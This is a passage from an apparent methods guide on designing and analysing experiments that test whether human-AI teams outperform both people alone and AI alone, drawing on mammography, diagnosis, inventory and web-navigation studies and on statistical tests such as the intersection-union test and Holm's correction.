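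In the trial that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, two radiologists read every scan in the group without AI. In the AI group, software first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the score. On the riskier scans, they first looked without any marks and could then see marks on suspicious areas.

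This is a demanding comparison because "human alone" means two experienced people, so it already controls for a second person's advice. In an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, the AI group did better with 44% less reading.

The trial had no AI-alone condition, and the software never analysed the scans in the control group. So the trial is good evidence that radiologists with AI do better than radiologists without it, but it can't show that they do better than the AI alone. The radiologists were told to recall women whose scans were in the riskiest 1% unless the alarm was obviously false, so the software might have found some of the extra cancers by itself.

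The trial's own data could give a partial answer. For women in the AI group, researchers could choose a risk-score cutoff that would recall as many women as the radiologists did, then count the cancers among women who scored above it. This would probably underrate the AI, because a cancer that the software flagged but the radiologists dismissed would count only if it was found later.

Another Swedish study did include the AI by itself. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, had two radiologists and an AI read the scans of the same 55,581 women independently. If any of the three saw something suspicious, two radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. The researchers could then work out what each combination of first readers would have found:

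| First readers | Cancers found | Women recalled who had no cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | 1,379 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 261 | 1,295 |
| AI alone | 246 | 615 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 269 | 1,447 |

The second row is a mechanical combination, because the radiologist read the scan without seeing the AI's result and a fixed rule sent the case on if either flagged it. Using the AI instead of a second radiologist led to 11 more cancers found and 84 fewer needless recalls, so the benefit came from more than just having a second opinion.

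It is harder to tell whether the radiologist and the AI together did better than the AI alone. They found 15 more cancers but needlessly recalled 680 more women, about 45 for each extra cancer. Under this rule, adding a reader can never reduce the number of cancers found, so a higher count alone isn't evidence of complementarity. Researchers have to include false alarms in the score and state how many they would accept to find one more cancer.

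Dembrower and colleagues also set the AI's alarm threshold so that the AI and one radiologist together would find slightly more cancers than two radiologists, which was not the best setting for the AI alone. The AI alone led to about half as many recalls as the two radiologists, so with a lower threshold it might well have found more cancers than they did. It also worked alone only for the first reading. Two radiologists still decided on every recall, and they could see the AI's results when deciding.

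Taking the value of hints from one study and the AI's own score from the other would be unreliable, because the two studies used different software in different hospitals and measured different things. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled them with a Korean study and found a detection rate 1.13 times as high with AI (interval 0.83 to 1.55), but advised against using the figure because the three studies addressed different questions. To find out whether radiologists need to see the AI's hints, a trial would have to use the same software in three groups: one where radiologists see the hints, one where a fixed rule combines separate readings, and one where the AI reads alone at its best threshold.

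## Assigning people, ordering the steps, and giving practice and feedback

After choosing the conditions, the experimenter has to decide which people go into which condition, when they see the hint, and how much they can learn during the experiment. These decisions don't affect the AI alone, which can attempt every task instance as often as needed, but they can greatly change the scores of people and teams. In one experiment described below, people who answered before consulting the AI scored 67%, while those who could consult it immediately scored 49%.

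### Different people or the same people

Some people are much better than others at finding their way around Wikipedia. If one group plays with hints and another plays without them, part of the difference between the groups comes from who was in each. Having everyone play both ways avoids this by comparing each person with themselves. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) compares the same people's decisions with and without a bonus to test whether the bonus changes how much they rely on an AI.

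The saving depends on r, the correlation between people's scores with hints and their scores without. If scores vary equally in both conditions, then for the same precision

people needed when everyone does both ÷ people needed in separate groups = (1 − r) / 2

With r = 0.5, 50 people who play both ways give the same precision as 200 people split into two groups. With r = 0, the design still halves the number of people needed, but only because each person plays twice as many games. In a game with as much luck as the 2011 web game, r may be low unless each person plays many games.

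The drawback is carry-over. Someone who has played with hints may remember that articles about countries have lots of useful links, and go on using them when the hints are gone. People also can't play the same game twice, because they would remember the route. The usual remedy is counterbalancing, with two sets of games and four randomly assigned groups:

| Group | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
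| 1 | No hints, set A | Hints, set B |
| 2 | No hints, set B | Hints, set A |
| 3 | Hints, set A | No hints, set B |
| 4 | Hints, set B | No hints, set A |

If half the people start with hints and half start alone, and practice makes everyone 5 points better in the second block, both conditions gain 2.5 points on average and the difference between them stays the same. This counterbalancing fails when one condition teaches more than the other. Suppose people score 70% alone and 78% with hints, but those who start with hints learn enough to score 74% alone afterwards. The human-alone average rises to 72%, and the measured benefit of hints falls from 8 points to 6. Experimenters can check for this by comparing the unaided scores of people who started with hints and people who didn't. If the scores differ, experimenters can still compare the conditions using only the first blocks, though less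 precisely.

Without counterbalancing, the effects of practice and hints are hard to separate. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) had everyone make forecasts with a company's AI in rounds 1 and 2, a personal AI in rounds 3 and 4, and a human expert in rounds 5 and 6. A difference between those rounds could come from practice or the particular forecasts. In a later part, the researchers shuffled the conditions within groups of four rounds, which largely avoids the problem.

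For web navigation, where hints probably teach people something, it seems safer to use different people in each condition and recover some of the precision by having everyone play a few unaided games first. Adjusting for the score on those games reduces the number of people needed by a fraction r², where r here is the correlation between that score and the main score. The reduction is a quarter at r = 0.5 and about half at r = 0.7. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, did this with 240 trainee teachers, who first answered six questions without AI. Each extra 10 points on those questions was associated with 54% higher odds of a right answer in the main task.

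### Answering before or after the hint

In many experiments, people give their own answer, see the AI's, and then give a final answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calls this the judge-advisor system and also measures people's confidence before and after the advice. The procedure shows every change of mind, but answering first may make people think harder or cling to their first answer. Showing the hint at once is closer to how people use most software, but it hides what they would have chosen without the hint.

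Yan compared the two orders directly. Trainee teachers read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. An answer counted as right only if both matched the experts' choice. One group answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, another saw the recommendation from the start, and a third had no AI. Each person with AI saw six correct recommendations and six that contained a deliberate mistake. For each scenario, half of each AI group saw the correct recommendation and half saw the wrong one, so the difficulty of the scenarios can't explain the difference in results between good and bad advice.

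| | Answer first | Hint first |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers when the hint was wrong | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Right answers when the hint was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Wrong hints copied in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |

Answering first protected people well against wrong hints and made no significant difference when the hints were right. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports a similar pattern from two experiments with legal judgments. People who judged first were more accurate when the AI was wrong, while the advantage of seeing correct advice first was not significant in the larger experiment.

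The value of this protection depends on how often the AI is wrong. If answering first gains 16 points on wrong hints and loses 1 point on right ones, it helps overall with any AI that is right less than about 94% of the time. But Yan's confidence interval also includes a loss of roughly 10 points on right hints. With a loss that large, answering first would help only if the AI were wrong in nearly 40% of cases or more, and few people would want hints from such an AI.

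The drawback of having people answer before they see the AI's hint is clearer when experts work with a good AI. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists check X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag at once agreed with it 71% of the time, against 65% for those who answered first. Those who answered first then hardly used the AI, changing only 70 of their 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those that disagreed with it. The hints therefore can't have changed their accuracy by more than 0.7 percentage points in either direction.

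The AI alone was 94% accurate, compared with 91% for the radiologists with the hint first and 90% with the answer first. Accuracy is a poor measure here because only 7% of the findings were present, so marking every dog as healthy would have scored 93%. The AI scored higher because it raised fewer false alarms, although the radiologists detected slightly more of the findings that were present.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a similar comparison with 70 physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026). The AI alone scored 87% according to the results section and 90% according to the abstract,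 so neither order showed any sign of complementarity.

In their experiment, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI before it gave its opinion. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently, but it appeared from the transcripts to take the physicians' answers into account. An experimenter who wants a second opinion should generate the hint before the AI sees the person's answer.

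Answering first can also make people use the AI more. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two well-known puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Participants could click on up to three prepared questions to ChatGPT per puzzle, and its answers were always accurate. People scored 33% without AI, 49% when they could consult it at once, and 67% when they answered first. Those with immediate access clicked on an average of 0.63 questions over both puzzles, compared with 1.33 for those who answered first. Many people with immediate access probably saw no reason to ask about a puzzle that looked easy. The experiment used only two puzzles and an AI that never erred, so it is weak evidence about other tasks or about AI that makes mistakes.

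| Experiment | Answer first | Hint first | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, teaching scenarios | 59% | 52% | 50% |
| Hussein Keke and colleagues, puzzles | 67% | 49% | 100% |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Fogliato and colleagues, X-rays | 90% | 91% | 94% |

In the first two rows, the researchers set the AI's accuracy themselves. Answering first helped a lot when half of the hints were wrong, and when people would otherwise not have asked for help. With realistic and fairly accurate AI, answering first made little difference or slightly lowered the score.

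First answers can also stand in for the human-alone condition, which saves recruiting a separate group. Everett and colleagues got their human-alone score of 75% this way. But people who know help is coming may not try as hard. Hussein Keke and colleagues measured both, and first answers scored no worse (38%) than the answers of people who never got AI (33%). However, with about 40 to 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate drop in effort.

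The main comparison should use the order people will use in practice. A separate group can answer before seeing the hint, which provides data for measuring how people rely on hints. In web navigation, choosing a link twice on every page would make the game slower and rather different. The experimenter could instead ask for the person's own choice on a random fifth of the pages, just before the hint appears.

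### Practice and feedback

Over a session, people can get better at the task and learn when to trust the AI, but most experiments give them little chance to do the latter. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-coded the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, no practice and a median of 30 trials, and never told people the right answers. Of the 10 studies that did give this outcome feedback, only three tracked how people's use of the AI changed.

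Thirty trials are not many, even with feedback. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a person sees about six of its errors, which is hardly enough to learn what kinds of cases it gets wrong.

Berger and colleagues then compared the complementarity effect in studies with and without feedback. The figures are Hedges' g, with 95% credible intervals, the ranges that contain the true value with 95% probability according to their model:

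| Studies | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| With AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Without AI explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |

They interpret this to mean that explanations help only when people can find out whether the explained answer was right. An explanation makes a wrong answer sound more convincing, and without feedback people can't tell that it is wrong. This is plausible, and the contrast between −0.31 and +0.30 is striking.

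This is still weak evidence that feedback causes complementarity. All three intervals for studies with feedback include zero. The +0.30 comes from 24 effect sizes in five papers, and those papers differed from the rest in other ways. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, one of the five, matched the AI's accuracy to people's, which favours complementarity with or without feedback. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned who got feedback.

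Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the meta-analysis's other explanatory factors included, and the direction of the results stayed the same. They also argue that the real benefit may be larger, because most studies average over all trials, including early trials before people have learned anything.

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports two experiments that varied feedback and measured how far people moved from their own first estimate towards the AI's. Feedback increased this movement by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments, while explanations had a smaller and less reliable effect. Moving towards the AI improves the result only when the AI is closer to the truth, so the finding shows greater reliance on the AI but doesn't establish complementarity. Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated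 factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), the press release for the published version of Berger and colleagues' work, still calls for experiments that vary learning opportunities directly.

An experimenter could cross hints with feedback, so that some people get both, some get only one and some get neither. People without hints need feedback too, because it also teaches the task. If only people with hints got it, they might do better because of the feedback rather than the AI. The right answers used as feedback also have to come from an independent source. Stefan Herzog, one of the researchers, points out in the release that a chatbot's answers can be wrong and so don't count as independent feedback.

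In the Wikipedia game, showing people the shortest route after each game would work well. Telling them after each click whether they had got closer to the target would be a second hint. If real users would never learn the right answers, or only years later, as in cancer screening, the main comparison should leave feedback out.

Practice rounds teach people the rules, the interface, and how accurate the AI is. In one experiment in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), the AI was 85% accurate in practice but only 58.3% accurate in the main trials, because the researchers had reversed some of its correct predictions to see whether people would notice. In a test of complementarity, a gap like this would lead people to trust the AI too much and would lower the team's performance. Practice cases should have about the same rate of AI errors as the main cases, and the same kinds of errors.

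### Participants, pay and dropout

Experts don't necessarily form better teams with AI than members of the public do. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with people from Prolific, a site that recruits paid study participants, on decisions about tutoring. The Prolific participants did slightly better overall (p = 0.021), although the two groups didn't differ significantly without AI. The task may not have required much of what tutors know. The experimenter should therefore use the pilot to test whether the intended users do better than the public without AI, and recruit the intended users for the main study if the claim is about them.

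Pay affects how much effort people put into checking hints. Someone on a flat fee earns the most per hour by immediately accepting every hint. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, team performance differed between bonus schemes by up to 6 points when the AI was stronger than people, and by up to 9 points when people were stronger. A bonus for each correct decision, or for each game won, makes it worthwhile to overrule a bad hint. The bonus rate should be the same in every condition. Of the 370 effect sizes that Berger and colleagues coded, 141 came from conditions with performance-based pay, and another 141 had no information about pay.

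Dropout can undo the random assignment. Suppose 100 people working without hints would average 70%, but the weakest 20, who would average 50%, get frustrated and leave. The remaining 80 average 75%. If the group with hints averages 78% and nobody leaves it, augmentation appears to be 3 points instead of 8.

Exclusions by the researchers have the same effect. Hussein Keke and colleagues removed 17 people whose reports of using ChatGPT didn't match the records, a mismatch that could hardly occur in someone without ChatGPT. This left 50 people without AI, 41 who could use it at once and 39 who answered before using it. If 50 people started in each group, all 20 exclusions (including three for inattention) came from the groups with AI. Careless people would then have been removed from those groups but kept in the comparison group.

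Yan handled this better. After excluding 22 people for inattention or rushing, Yan repeated the main comparison with everyone originally assigned to the two AI groups. The advantage of answering first when the advice was wrong barely changed. Experimenters should do the same and report how many people left each condition and when.

### Participants who secretly use AI

Online participants in the human-alone condition may ask a chatbot for help. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) checked for chatbot use among 250 people who took a survey about drones in July and August 2025. They used keystrokes, pasted text and switches between browser tabs to judge whether each person had written at least one open-ended answer with a language model. They flagged fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific but more than 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which supplied the players for the 2011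 web game.

These rates may not carry over to experiments with hints. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI, and they looked only at written answers. Someone who reads an answer off a phone and clicks on it leaves no pasted text. The survey also took place before AI agents that can operate a browser were widely available. In the researchers' trials, such agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to take surveys meant for people, but an experimenter can't count on that.

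Even modest covert use of an outside AI distorts the comparison. If people score 70% alone and the AI scores 90%, use by 8% of them raises the human-alone score to 71.6%. If 80% of them used it, the score would be 86%, well above the team's 78% in the running example, and the hints would seem to do harm.

Covert use of another AI in the team condition is worse, because it can make complementarity appear where there is none. Suppose the team would score 78% without covert use, and the AI that gives the hints scores 80%. If 30% of participants ignore the hints and copy from an AI that scores 90%, the team's average rises to 81.6%. The experimenter would wrongly report that people improved on the hint-giving AI, because some participants had copied from a more accurate one.

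The simplest precaution is to ask people not to use AI. Xu and Malkin found no sign of AI use among 50 Prolific participants they had asked not to use it, though there was little AI use to begin with. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the answers. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and including questions and instructions aimed at AI. In a navigation game, it would also help to limit the time per click and log when the player leaves the window. For a small study with an important claim, it may be worth paying for supervised sessions.

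### A later round without hints

People who do well with hints may be learning the task or losing the ability to do it alone, and their scores with hints look the same either way. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) describes a field experiment in which students did better than a control group while they had an ordinary GPT-4 chat, but worse than the control group after it was taken away. A tutoring version of the same model, with guidance from teachers, largely avoided this loss.

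If people do get worse on their own, augmentation can seem to grow while everything declines. Heydari gives this example:

| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Team | 90 | 85 |
| Human alone | 80 | 70 |
| AI alone | 75 | 75 |
| Augmentation | +10 | +15 |
| Complementarity effect | +10 | +10 |

The team scores 5 points lower than before, but its lead over the human alone has grown by half. The complementarity effect also hides the decline, because the AI alone now scores higher than the human alone. A long study should therefore report all the scores, not only the differences between them.

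To measure how the hints affected people's skill, the experimenter needs a final round with new task instances and no hints for anyone. The human-alone group has to take part too, so that the experimenter can estimate what the people who had hints would have learned by practising without them.

Yan invited all participants back after about two weeks for six new scenarios without AI. Those who had answered before seeing the hint got 47.2% right, those who had seen the hint first got 40.8%, and those who had never had AI got 45.2%. This order is consistent with hints hindering learning when people see them first, but the 6-point difference between the two AI groups could easily be chance (p = 0.12). Thirty people didn't return, and the ranking would change if all of them had returned and answered correctly. An experimenter would need about 220 people to return in each group for an 80% chance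 of detecting a 6-point difference, so it makes sense to hold back part of the payment until participants return.

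## Testing two comparisons at once

To demonstrate complementarity, an experiment has to show both that the team does better than people alone and that it does better than the AI alone. If people score 70%, the AI 80% and the team 81%, a large study will leave little doubt about the team's 11-point lead over people, but its one-point lead over the AI may still be noise. Without a real lead over the AI, there is only augmentation, meaning that the team does better than people alone.

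### The intersection-union test

The experimenter runs two one-sided tests, one comparing the team with people alone and the other comparing it with AI alone, and claims complementarity only if both are significant at the same level α. In a one-sided test, only a lead for the team counts as a success. The level α is the risk of a false positive that the experimenter accepts, such as 5%. Statisticians call this combined procedure an intersection-union test, and its p-value is the larger of the two tests' p-values.

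A claim of complementarity requires success in both tests, so running two tests doesn't call for a stricter α. If the team is really no better than the AI, a false claim requires a lucky result in the test against the AI, which happens at most α of the time, whatever the other test shows. The same reasoning applies if the team is no better than people. A stricter α is usually needed when any one success is enough, because each test adds another chance of a false positive. The US medicines regulator, the FDA, calculates in its guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) that ten independent tests at 2.5% each have a 22% chance of producing at least one.

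Roger Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proved this for any number of tests. His example was upholstery fabric, which a buyer should accept only if it meets every standard, such as those for strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. Berger could not find an earlier general description of this simple method, only special cases such as a 1978 test for comparing regression lines.

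He also worked out that the risk of a false positive reaches α when a product barely fails one standard and easily meets all the others. The equivalent in a human-AI experiment is a team that does exactly as well as the AI and far better than people. Past results suggest that something close to this is common.

Laska and Meisner (1989), in *Testing Whether an Identified Treatment Is Best*, studied the same procedure for comparing one treatment with several others. They called it the min test because the smallest ratio of lead to uncertainty decides the outcome. They showed it is the best test at level α among those in which a larger lead never counts against the treatment.

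Trials of drug combinations have a similar aim. The FDA's draft guidance *Development of Cancer Drugs for Use in Novel Combination* (2025) recommends randomly assigning patients, where feasible, to the combination, each drug alone or standard treatment. It treats summary figures from earlier published studies as useful only for generating hypotheses. An AI's score on a published benchmark is likewise a weak substitute for running the AI on the experiment's own tasks.

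Requiring two successes lowers power, the chance of detecting a real effect. If each test has 80% power and the two are independent, both succeed only 64% of the time. The FDA therefore suggests about 90% power for each. The loss is smaller in a human-AI experiment because both comparisons use the same team scores, so they tend to succeed or fail together.

Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022) object in *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"* that this rule can be much stricter than necessary. If neither effect exists, two independent tests at 2.5% are both significant only 0.06% of the time. Testing each at about 16% would raise that rate to 2.5%.

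Their calculation is correct, but it applies when the treatment might do nothing. Suppose the team does far better than people but only as well as the AI. The test against people will then succeed almost every time, and with the looser threshold the experimenter would falsely claim complementarity about 16% of the time. This situation is likely when the AI is strong, so using the full standard for each test is safer.

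### Re-analysing the 2011 web game

Milani Fard and Pineau never tested the team against the program, but their published figures are enough to reconstruct that test.

For "marriage", 86 people with hints found 0.69 more pages on average than 86 people without them, with p = 0.012. In groups of this size, that p-value corresponds to t ≈ 2.54. The formula for t is

t = difference ÷ (s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

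where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes and s is the standard deviation of individual scores, so s must be about 1.78 hits. If the AI's scores vary by the same amount, the team's lead of 0.75 hits over the AI gives

t = 0.75 ÷ (1.78 × √(1/86 + 1/1000)) ≈ 3.7.

The same steps work for the other words:

| Target word | Lead over people | t | Standard deviation | Lead over AI | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
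| Marriage | 0.69 | 2.5 | 1.78 | 0.75 | 3.7 |
| Military | 0.75 | 2.0 | 2.38 | 0.89 | 3.5 |
| Book | 0.72 | 2.5 | 1.94 | 0.62 | 2.8 |
| Animal | 0.24 | 0.7 | 2.35 | 0.92 | 4.1 |

A t of about 1.97 or more is significant at the usual two-sided 5% level, which is the same as 2.5% one-sided. The team's lead over the AI is significant for all four words. Three of the words pass both tests, though "military" only just does. "Animal" fails because the team's lead over people is too small.

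This calculation assumes that the paper's p-values are two-sided. The paper doesn't specify this, but they almost certainly are, because a one-sided p-value of 0.46 for "animal" would imply a standard deviation of about 17 hits in a game where the maximum score is ten.

The assumption about the AI's spread matters little, because an average over 1,000 games is precise. Even if every AI game for "book" had ended with no hits or ten, the widest possible spread, t would fall only from 2.8 to about 2.4.

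The comparison with people is weaker than the comparison with the AI for every word, mainly because each group without hints had fewer than 100 players. The results for "book" also show why it is a mistake to test the team only against the higher scorer. The AI did slightly better than people on that word (3.77 hits against 3.67), but the team's lead over people is less certain than its lead over the AI.

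So the original conclusion that the team outperformed both people alone and AI alone holds for three words, each taken separately. But the calculation doesn't correct the design, in which the AI picked its keywords at random from a list.

### Testing words separately or together

Testing four words gives four chances to get a significant result by luck, and the published p-values are not corrected for this. Whether the gains remain significant after a correction depends on what the experimenter wants to claim.

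Holm's correction is a good choice for claims about individual words. For each word, we use the larger of its two p-values, which here is the one from the comparison with people. With four words, we compare the smallest of these p-values with 0.05 ÷ 4 = 0.0125, the next with 0.05 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.017, the next with 0.025 and the last with 0.05, stopping at the first failure. "Marriage" (0.012) and "book" (0.014) pass, but "military" (0.049) does not. We can therefore claim complementarity for "marriage" and "book", with at most a 5% risk that either claim is a false positive.

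But the experiment used seven target words. Bonferroni's correction divides α by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.007, and none of the four reported words passes. Holm's correction starts from the same threshold, so none would pass that either. Correcting for all seven words makes sense if the results influenced which words appeared in the paper, but it is probably too strict if the other three were missing only for lack of data.

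The experimenter can also combine the results across words, giving more weight to the more precise ones. People with hints then found about 0.6 more pages than people alone (z ≈ 3.9, where z is the gain divided by its standard error) and about 0.8 more than the AI (z ≈ 7). If the three missing words had as much data as the others and showed no gain, the gain over people alone would still be about 0.35 pages (z ≈ 3.0).

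Pooling assumes that different people played for each word, which the paper doesn't establish. If the same people had played for all four words and their results correlated at 0.3, z would fall from 3.9 to about 2.9.

The pooled result supports complementarity on average over these four words, but not for each word. The average is probably the most useful answer, because few people care specifically about finding pages that contain "marriage". In a new experiment, it would be best to choose the pooled gain as the main outcome in advance and treat the separate words as extra detail.

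### How many people to recruit

For a comparison between two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 (z_α + z_power)² ÷ d²

where d is the expected difference in standard deviations. For a one-sided α of 5% and 90% power, the two z-values are 1.645 and 1.282. A difference of 0.3 standard deviations then requires about 190 people in each group. With a one-sided α of 2.5%, the number rises to about 234.

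The groups in the 2011 game were much smaller, with 86 players in each. At that size, a true gain of 0.3 standard deviations would reach two-sided significance only about half the time, so it is not surprising that one word out of four failed the test, even if the hints helped with all of them.

The comparison with the AI alone needs about half as many people with hints as the comparison with people alone to detect the same difference, because the AI can repeat the tasks until its average is nearly exact. If people with hints score 0.3 standard deviations higher than both, 190 people per group give about 90% power in the comparison with people alone and 99% in the comparison with the AI, so the chance of passing both tests is close to 90%.

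When the AI is strong, however, the team's lead over the AI is usually much smaller than its lead over people alone. Suppose people score 70%, the AI scores 80%, and the experimenter hopes for a team score of 82.5%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. About a dozen people in each group would be enough to detect the 12.5-point lead over people, but detecting the 2.5-point lead over the AI would take about 140 people with hints. Most participants should then get hints, as long as enough work without them to measure reliably how well people do alone.

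### Tasks as a source of error

Recruiting more people doesn't help if there are too few tasks. The benefit of hints differs from one task to another, and an experimenter who wants to draw conclusions about similar tasks has tested only a sample of them. The standard error of the gain over people is roughly

√(2s²/n + τ²/k)

where s is the standard deviation between people, n is the number of people in each group, τ is the standard deviation of the true gain between tasks, and k is the number of tasks.

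Suppose s is 10 points, τ is 5 points, and each group has 190 people who all do the same three tasks. The standard error is about 3.1 points. Doubling the number of people only lowers it to 3.0, while using 25 tasks instead of three lowers it to 1.4.

The analysis has to account for both sources of error. Treating every answer as independent makes a study with many answers to a few tasks look far more precise than it is. Xu and colleagues avoided this with a mixed model, a regression that allows for differences in participants' ability and questions' difficulty. They also applied Holm's correction to their comparisons with people alone and AI alone. The correction makes sense for reporting each comparison separately, but the joint claim of complementarity doesn't need it.

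A simpler method is to calculate the average gain for each task and run a t-test on those averages. For the four words in the 2011 game, the gains over people were 0.69, 0.75, 0.72 and 0.24, which gives t ≈ 5.0 with three degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.02). The gains over the AI were even more consistent. The four words are a small, non-random sample, but this suggests that the result doesn't depend on any one word.

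### The inventory experiment and who gains

The classroom experiment by Baek and colleagues tested both comparisons and also examined how many individuals gained. Each of the 69 participants was to manage the stock of three products: a swimsuit, a blazer and a pair of trousers. The researchers randomly assigned a different way of working to each product:

- In one, people saw an order suggested by a conventional formula and made the decision. This was the stand-in for human alone.
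- In another, which was the team condition, they also saw a language model's recommended order and its reasoning.
- In the third, the model placed the orders and people could send it written advice every four periods.

Some people ran out of time or stopped for other reasons, leaving 187 results instead of 207. For AI alone, the model managed each product 100 times, using the formula's suggestion but no human input.

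The team's normalised profit score was 0.0675 higher than that of people alone (one-sided p = 0.00025), after adjustment for differences between people and between products. The team also did better than the AI alone (p = 0.000009), so the experiment passes the intersection-union test with p = 0.00025. When people could only send advice, the average score was 0.464, a little below the AI's 0.482, so the gain depended on people making the final decision.

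Baek and colleagues also tested the complementarity effect directly. The effect was 0.0496, an improvement of about 10% over the better solo benchmark. They used a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the actual participants and recalculates the effect each time. After 10,000 rounds, the one-sided p-value was 0.0001. But every round used the same three products, so the evidence is strong for those products but much weaker for managing stock in general.

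A group can also show a positive effect even if no one in it beats both their own solo score and the AI's. Suppose half of the people score 60 alone, the other half score 90, and the AI scores 80. People average 75, so the team is compared with the AI's 80. With hints, the weaker people copy the AI and score 80, while the stronger ones ignore it and still score 90. The team averages 85, a complementarity effect of +5.

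To find out whether this explained their result, Baek and colleagues defined an individual effect as a person's score with hints minus either their solo score or the AI's score, whichever was higher. They couldn't measure this for any one person because nobody managed the same product both with and without hints, but they could estimate the average by comparing two groups of people.

They also proved a lower limit on the share of people who gained. Suppose 70% of people would score at most 50 if given the better of their own score and the AI's, but only 40% would with hints. Then at least 30% must have gained from the hints. The estimated limit comes from the score at which this gap is largest.

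| Product | Average individual effect | 95% interval | Minimum share who gained | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimsuit | 0.048 | 0.004 to 0.091 | 60.5% | 36.0% to 80.5% |
| Blazer | −0.012 | −0.037 to 0.009 | 30.2% | 12.0% to 58.0% |
| Trousers | 0.022 | −0.034 to 0.074 | 35.9% | 15.6% to 66.0% |

The individual effects average about 0.019, less than 40% of the effect for the group. If we treat the three products as a sample, the standard error of that average is about 0.017, so a true average of zero is quite possible. The rest of the group effect could come from stronger players ignoring the AI while weaker ones followed it, or from people being better than the AI on some products and worse on others.

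Baek and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of people gained, since all three intervals for the minimum share exclude zero. This evidence is less convincing than it looks because people can gain by luck. If people who were always worse than the AI changed its orders at random, about half might score above the AI's average and half below. The minimum share would then be about 50%, even though people had added nothing. For the blazer, at least 30% apparently gained, although the average effect was slightly negative.

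The estimate of the minimum share also tends to be too high, because it uses the largest gap between two noisy sets of scores and can never be negative. With about 21 people in each group, two groups with the same true distribution of scores could show a largest gap of around 19% on average. By this rough standard, only the swimsuit's 60.5% is clearly more than chance. There is good evidence of complementarity for the group as a whole on these products, but the number of individuals who gained is still quite uncertain.

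### Bias from choosing the highest score

Choosing the highest of several estimates can bias the complementarity effect in either direction. The formula subtracts the larger of the two solo scores, and if people and the AI are equally good, whichever scores higher has probably been a little lucky. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) proves that the highest of several unbiased estimates is, on average, at least as high as the highest true value.

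 The bias is largest when the two true scores are equal, and it makes the measured complementarity effect too *small*.

For two independent, normally distributed estimates of equal true means, *Valuing Winners* (2026) gives a formula for the average excess:

bias = √((SE₁² + SE₂²) ÷ 2π)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two solo scores. For "marriage" in the 2011 game, these are about 0.19 hits for people and 0.06 for the AI, so the bias is at most about 0.08 hits. The true complementarity effect could therefore be slightly larger than the measured 0.69.

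The bias matters more in small studies. With 50 people working alone and 50 runs of an equally good AI, it is about 0.08 standard deviations, a third of the average deficit of 0.23 that Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024. Most experiments probably have much less bias, because it shrinks quickly when one party is clearly better. The intersection-union test avoids the problem by comparing the team with both parties, so there is no need to identify which is better.

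Choosing the best of many hint settings is more dangerous, because it makes the team's score too high. Suppose an experimenter tries ten equally good settings with 50 people each, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The best-looking setting will appear about 2.2 points better than it is. If the scores are not normally distributed, the bias can be larger, up to 4.2 points according to a general limit in the 2013 paper. A bias of either size could make a team that only matches the AI appear to show complementarity.

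If the experimenter wants to test all ten settings on the same data, Holm's correction can control the risk of a false claim. The experimenter takes the larger of each setting's two p-values, then applies the correction to the resulting ten. But the winning setting's score will still be too high.

New data solve both problems. The experimenter picks one setting, recruits new participants, and runs both tests once. The wildfire study did not do this after choosing the best range of ε from 40 values. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) notes that an independent estimate of the winner is, on average, never higher than the best option's true value. It may be lower, because the experimenter may have picked the wrong setting, but it is an unbiased estimate of the value of the setting that users would get.

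### Which claims the results permit

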